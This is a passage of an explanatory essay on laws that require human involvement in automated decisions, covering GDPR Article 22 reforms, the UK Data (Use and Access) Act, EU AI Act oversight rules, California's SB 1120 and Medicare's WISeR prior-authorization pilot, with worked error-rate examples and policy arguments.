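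The judgment gives no figure for how much reliance is too much. How often people agree with a score is a poor measure of reliance, because they might have reached the same view without it. The judge in the Dane County bail trial agreed with the algorithm's recommendation in 75% of cases after seeing it, and in 70% of cases without seeing it. A lender could test how strongly its staff draw on a score by hiding it in a random sample of cases and making the same comparison.

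The European Commission proposed in late 2025 to loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the change would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, also criticises the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In February 2026, national governments had a compromise draft to consider, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The existing wording applies until an amendment takes effect.

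### Britain's looser rules

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has now replaced it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, lets organisations leave most significant decisions to an AI as long as they tell people about the decisions, let them comment on and contest them, and give them access to a person who can intervene. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

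The stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, including health data. An AI acting alone may use such data to make a significant decision only if the person concerned explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either authorised by law or necessary for a contract. Clearing a mammogram probably counts as a significant decision, because a mistake can delay cancer treatment. If it does, a British programme that let an AI clear women on its own would have to meet one of these conditions.

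The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It doesn't define "meaningful", though it tells organisations to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and it lets a minister specify by regulation what qualifies. The standard also varies with who is deciding:

| Who decides | Decisions covered | When a decision counts as automated |
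| --- | --- | --- |
| Most organisations | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | No meaningful human involvement |
| Police and other law enforcement | Only those with adverse effects of this kind | No meaningful human involvement |
| Intelligence services | Those that significantly affect someone | Nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision |

For the intelligence services, an opportunity to object is enough, whether or not anyone uses it. The police can skip the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable.

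For everyone else, the safeguards create an unusual split design in which the AI decides every case and a person sees only those that somebody complains about. This can work well for people who know that an AI decided and have the time to object. But suppose the benefits office let its AI decide alone, and it wrongly punished 900 innocent people. If one in ten complained and a caseworker corrected 90% of those decisions, 819 would still be punished, compared with 90 if a caseworker had to agree to every punishment in advance. Complaints also leave mistakes in people's favour uncorrected, because nobody contests them.

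### Oversight and double confirmation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. It sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for credit scoring, hiring, public benefits and policing. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer, which the article mentions by name.

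Article 14 therefore requires that people be able to overrule the AI, but for most systems it doesn't require anyone to approve each case. A design in which the AI advises and a person decides easily meets this requirement. A design that divides cases between the AI and people may also meet it, if someone monitors the AI's cases and can intervene.

The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is joint approval by the AI and two people, and the default is to do nothing.

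Suppose a system produces 1,000 wrong matches and each of two officers mistakenly accepts 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 10 of the wrong matches. But if each officer confirms 80% of the correct matches, both will confirm only 64%. The officers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the system searches for the most similar faces. Its mistakes are therefore lookalikes, and if one officer accepts a wrong match, the other may well accept it too. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, both would accept 37 wrong matches, still far fewer than the 100 that a single officer would accept.

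EU or national law can waive the double check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Wrong matches in these areas are among the most harmful.

None of these duties binds anyone yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, amended the Act to delay them. The rules for high-risk uses such as biometrics and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the amendments as targeted and says the Act's core requirements remain.

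### Refusals that need a clinician

American health insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning that they pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets approval first. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, but the ban doesn't mention approvals. A physician or another qualified professional must determine medical necessity, and must consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

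If the insurer lets its AI approve requests alone, only refusals require both the AI and a clinician to agree. A clinician decides any request the AI declines to approve, so the patient gets the treatment if either approves it.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, 1,000 of them for treatment the patient doesn't need. Its AI and clinician have the same error rates as the AI and radiologist in the made-up screening programme, and their errors are independent.

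| | AI may refuse alone | Clinician judges each refusal | Clinician signs every refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Necessary care refused | 900 | 90 | 900 |
| Unnecessary care approved | 150 | 320 | 150 |
| Requests a clinician handles | 0 | 1,750 | 1,750 |

The rule prevents 810 wrongful refusals and lets through 170 more unnecessary treatments. That is worthwhile unless approving one unnecessary treatment is more than about 4.8 times as bad as refusing a necessary one. Lawmakers have good reason to favour the patient, since a wrongful refusal leaves one sick person without care, while the cost of a needless approval is spread over everyone who pays premiums. But unnecessary surgery can also injure people, and a one-sided rule doesn't protect them, because no clinician has to review what the AI approves.

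The law's benefit vanishes if the clinician signs whatever the AI proposes, even though a clinician's name is then on every refusal.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, is testing a rule of this kind. Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began requiring prior authorization in six states for services it considers prone to fraud and waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. Doctors who don't ask in advance have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays.

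CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, while the aim is "auto-approvals" wherever possible. The model's Ohio contractor told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, according to records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group that is suing the agency for documents.

In this design, the same company runs the AI and employs the human reviewers, and CMS pays it a percentage of the savings from its reviews. CMS also audits decisions, pays only once however often a doctor resubmits a request, and withholds the payment if a refusal is overturned on appeal. But EFF found that a poor quality score lowers a company's pay by only 5% to 10%. A clinician whose employer earns more from refusals is a weaker check than one with no such interest.

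Refusal rates differ widely. EFF reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the Texas contractor approved about 62% of requests at first submission and 84% after physician review, so more than half of the requests that failed at first later succeeded. These are the company's own figures, and some doctors may have sent better paperwork in the meantime, but the increase suggests that the Texas physicians weren't just signing refusals.

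Requiring a clinician to approve refusals does little to prevent delays. CMS set a target of three days for an answer, but the Office of Senator Cantwell published figures from the University of Washington's hospitals showing that answers took 15 to 20 days on average and that almost 100 patients were waiting for injections. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS reprimanded the New Jersey contractor in February over 459 cases without a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. For a patient in pain, three weeks without an answer is much like a refusal, but no clinician had to approve the delay. The companies mostly blamed the delays on the rushed start.

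The first results concern how much treatment people received. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared health records from the six states with trends in the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that services CMS had planned to include but then left out showed no significant change, so the programme probably caused the drop. He adds that the records aren't limited to Medicare patients, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

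Neprash says the study can't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, so it can't show whether the clinicians caught the AI's mistakes. It compares the programme with having no prior authorization, but measuring what the clinicians add would require a comparison with AI-only refusals. The drop in care was largest in the first three months, when delays were severe, so some of those patients may have been waiting for treatment they later received.

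The programme's future is uncertain. In May, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that CMS had effectively given the companies authority to decide certain claims, and that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. Hanson reports that a House committee voted to cut off the programme's funding and that the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. In early December 2026, the programme was still running under a stopgap budget due to expire on 11 December.

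### Why insist on a person?

One argument for these laws is that somebody should have to answer for a decision that changes another person's life, and an AI can't be ashamed, disciplined or voted out. The European Commission gave a related reason in the early 1990s, while drafting the forerunner of Article 22. It feared that computer output looks so objective that officials would rely on it too much and give up their responsibility. If responsibility is the reason for requiring a person, that person has to judge the case before the decision takes effect. A tie-break design or joint approval of refusals ensures this better than an advice design, in which the person may simply sign what the AI recommends.

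Another argument appeals to dignity. Someone who loses her benefits or her liberty may feel she is owed individual consideration by somebody who understands what the loss means, not just treatment as a member of a group with a certain score. On this view, a human decision has value even if the AI is more accurate, though how much depends on what the person does. A judge who makes up his mind before a five-minute bail hearing gives the defendant very little individual consideration. A defendant whom a judge wrongly detains might well have preferred the more accurate algorithm.

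Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and get it changed, is a weaker requirement than having a person decide. The AI can make the first decision, as long as the affected person gets reasons they can dispute and a reviewer can reverse the outcome. A split design with a good appeal system could satisfy it. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that human judgment is often opaque and biased too, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may sometimes protect people better.

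Ben Green accepts the worries behind these laws but thinks the laws make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and found that most rely on people to spot an algorithm's errors, although the evidence largely contradicts the assumption that they can. A duty of oversight lets an agency adopt a flawed tool on the grounds that a person will correct it. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker who failed to overrule the tool, not on the officials who bought it or the company that built it.

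Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that staff can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the proposal. WISeR would have struggled to meet these requirements for evidence and approval. It started six months after it was announced, with software that one contractor said it hadn't fully tested, and without the submission to Congress that the auditors considered necessary.

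His criticism applies most strongly to rules that merely require a person to be present. It applies less when the AI and a clinician must both agree to a refusal, because even an imperfect clinician can only reduce the number of wrongful refusals by the AI. It still applies to some extent, because the promise of a clinician may persuade lawmakers to accept an AI that they would otherwise have rejected. Patients in traditional Medicare had rarely faced advance refusals before WISeR, so every wrongful refusal under the programme is an added harm to them, however carefully a clinician has reviewed it.

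### Letting the AI prevail

The opposite complaint is that such laws trust people too much. Debevoise & Plimpton, a corporate law firm that advises businesses on AI, made this case while the AI Act was still a proposal. Many of its clients would benefit from fewer duties to involve people, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits. The firm objects to the assumption that when a person and a machine disagree, the machine must be wrong. It proposes that the law let organisations choose among five ways of settling disagreements:

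- The AI ranks the candidates and a person selects from them, for instance in college admissions.
- The AI acts at once and a person can quickly reverse it, as when a bank blocks a suspicious card payment.
- The AI prevails, for instance when it stops a truck whose driver has fallen asleep.
- Either can trigger an action, such as a biopsy of a suspicious mole.
- The two check each other, and a person looks again if they clearly disagree, much as in PRAIM's safety net for mammograms.

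The examples don't go as far as the argument. In them, the AI makes the final decision only where delay is dangerous or the person is impaired. For job interviews, college places and insurance fraud investigations, the firm leaves the selection to a person, partly because the people affected expect it. A mole biopsy based only on the AI's judgment gives the patient an extra test, and wouldn't conflict with a law that requires a person to agree before an insurer refuses treatment.

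Laws that require a human decision conflict more with accuracy in cases such as bail, where most judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Guaranteeing every judge the final word in these cases reduces accuracy by a measurable amount. Somebody who values a human decision for its own sake may accept that loss, but should know roughly how large it is.

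Green and Debevoise & Plimpton both want organisations to assess how people and AI will work together instead of assuming that a person makes the system safe. They disagree about who should make the final decision on the design. Debevoise & Plimpton would have AI developers and users assess the options and adopt the best one, which leaves a company such as a WISeR contractor to judge an arrangement it profits from. Green would require public approval before a design is adopted.
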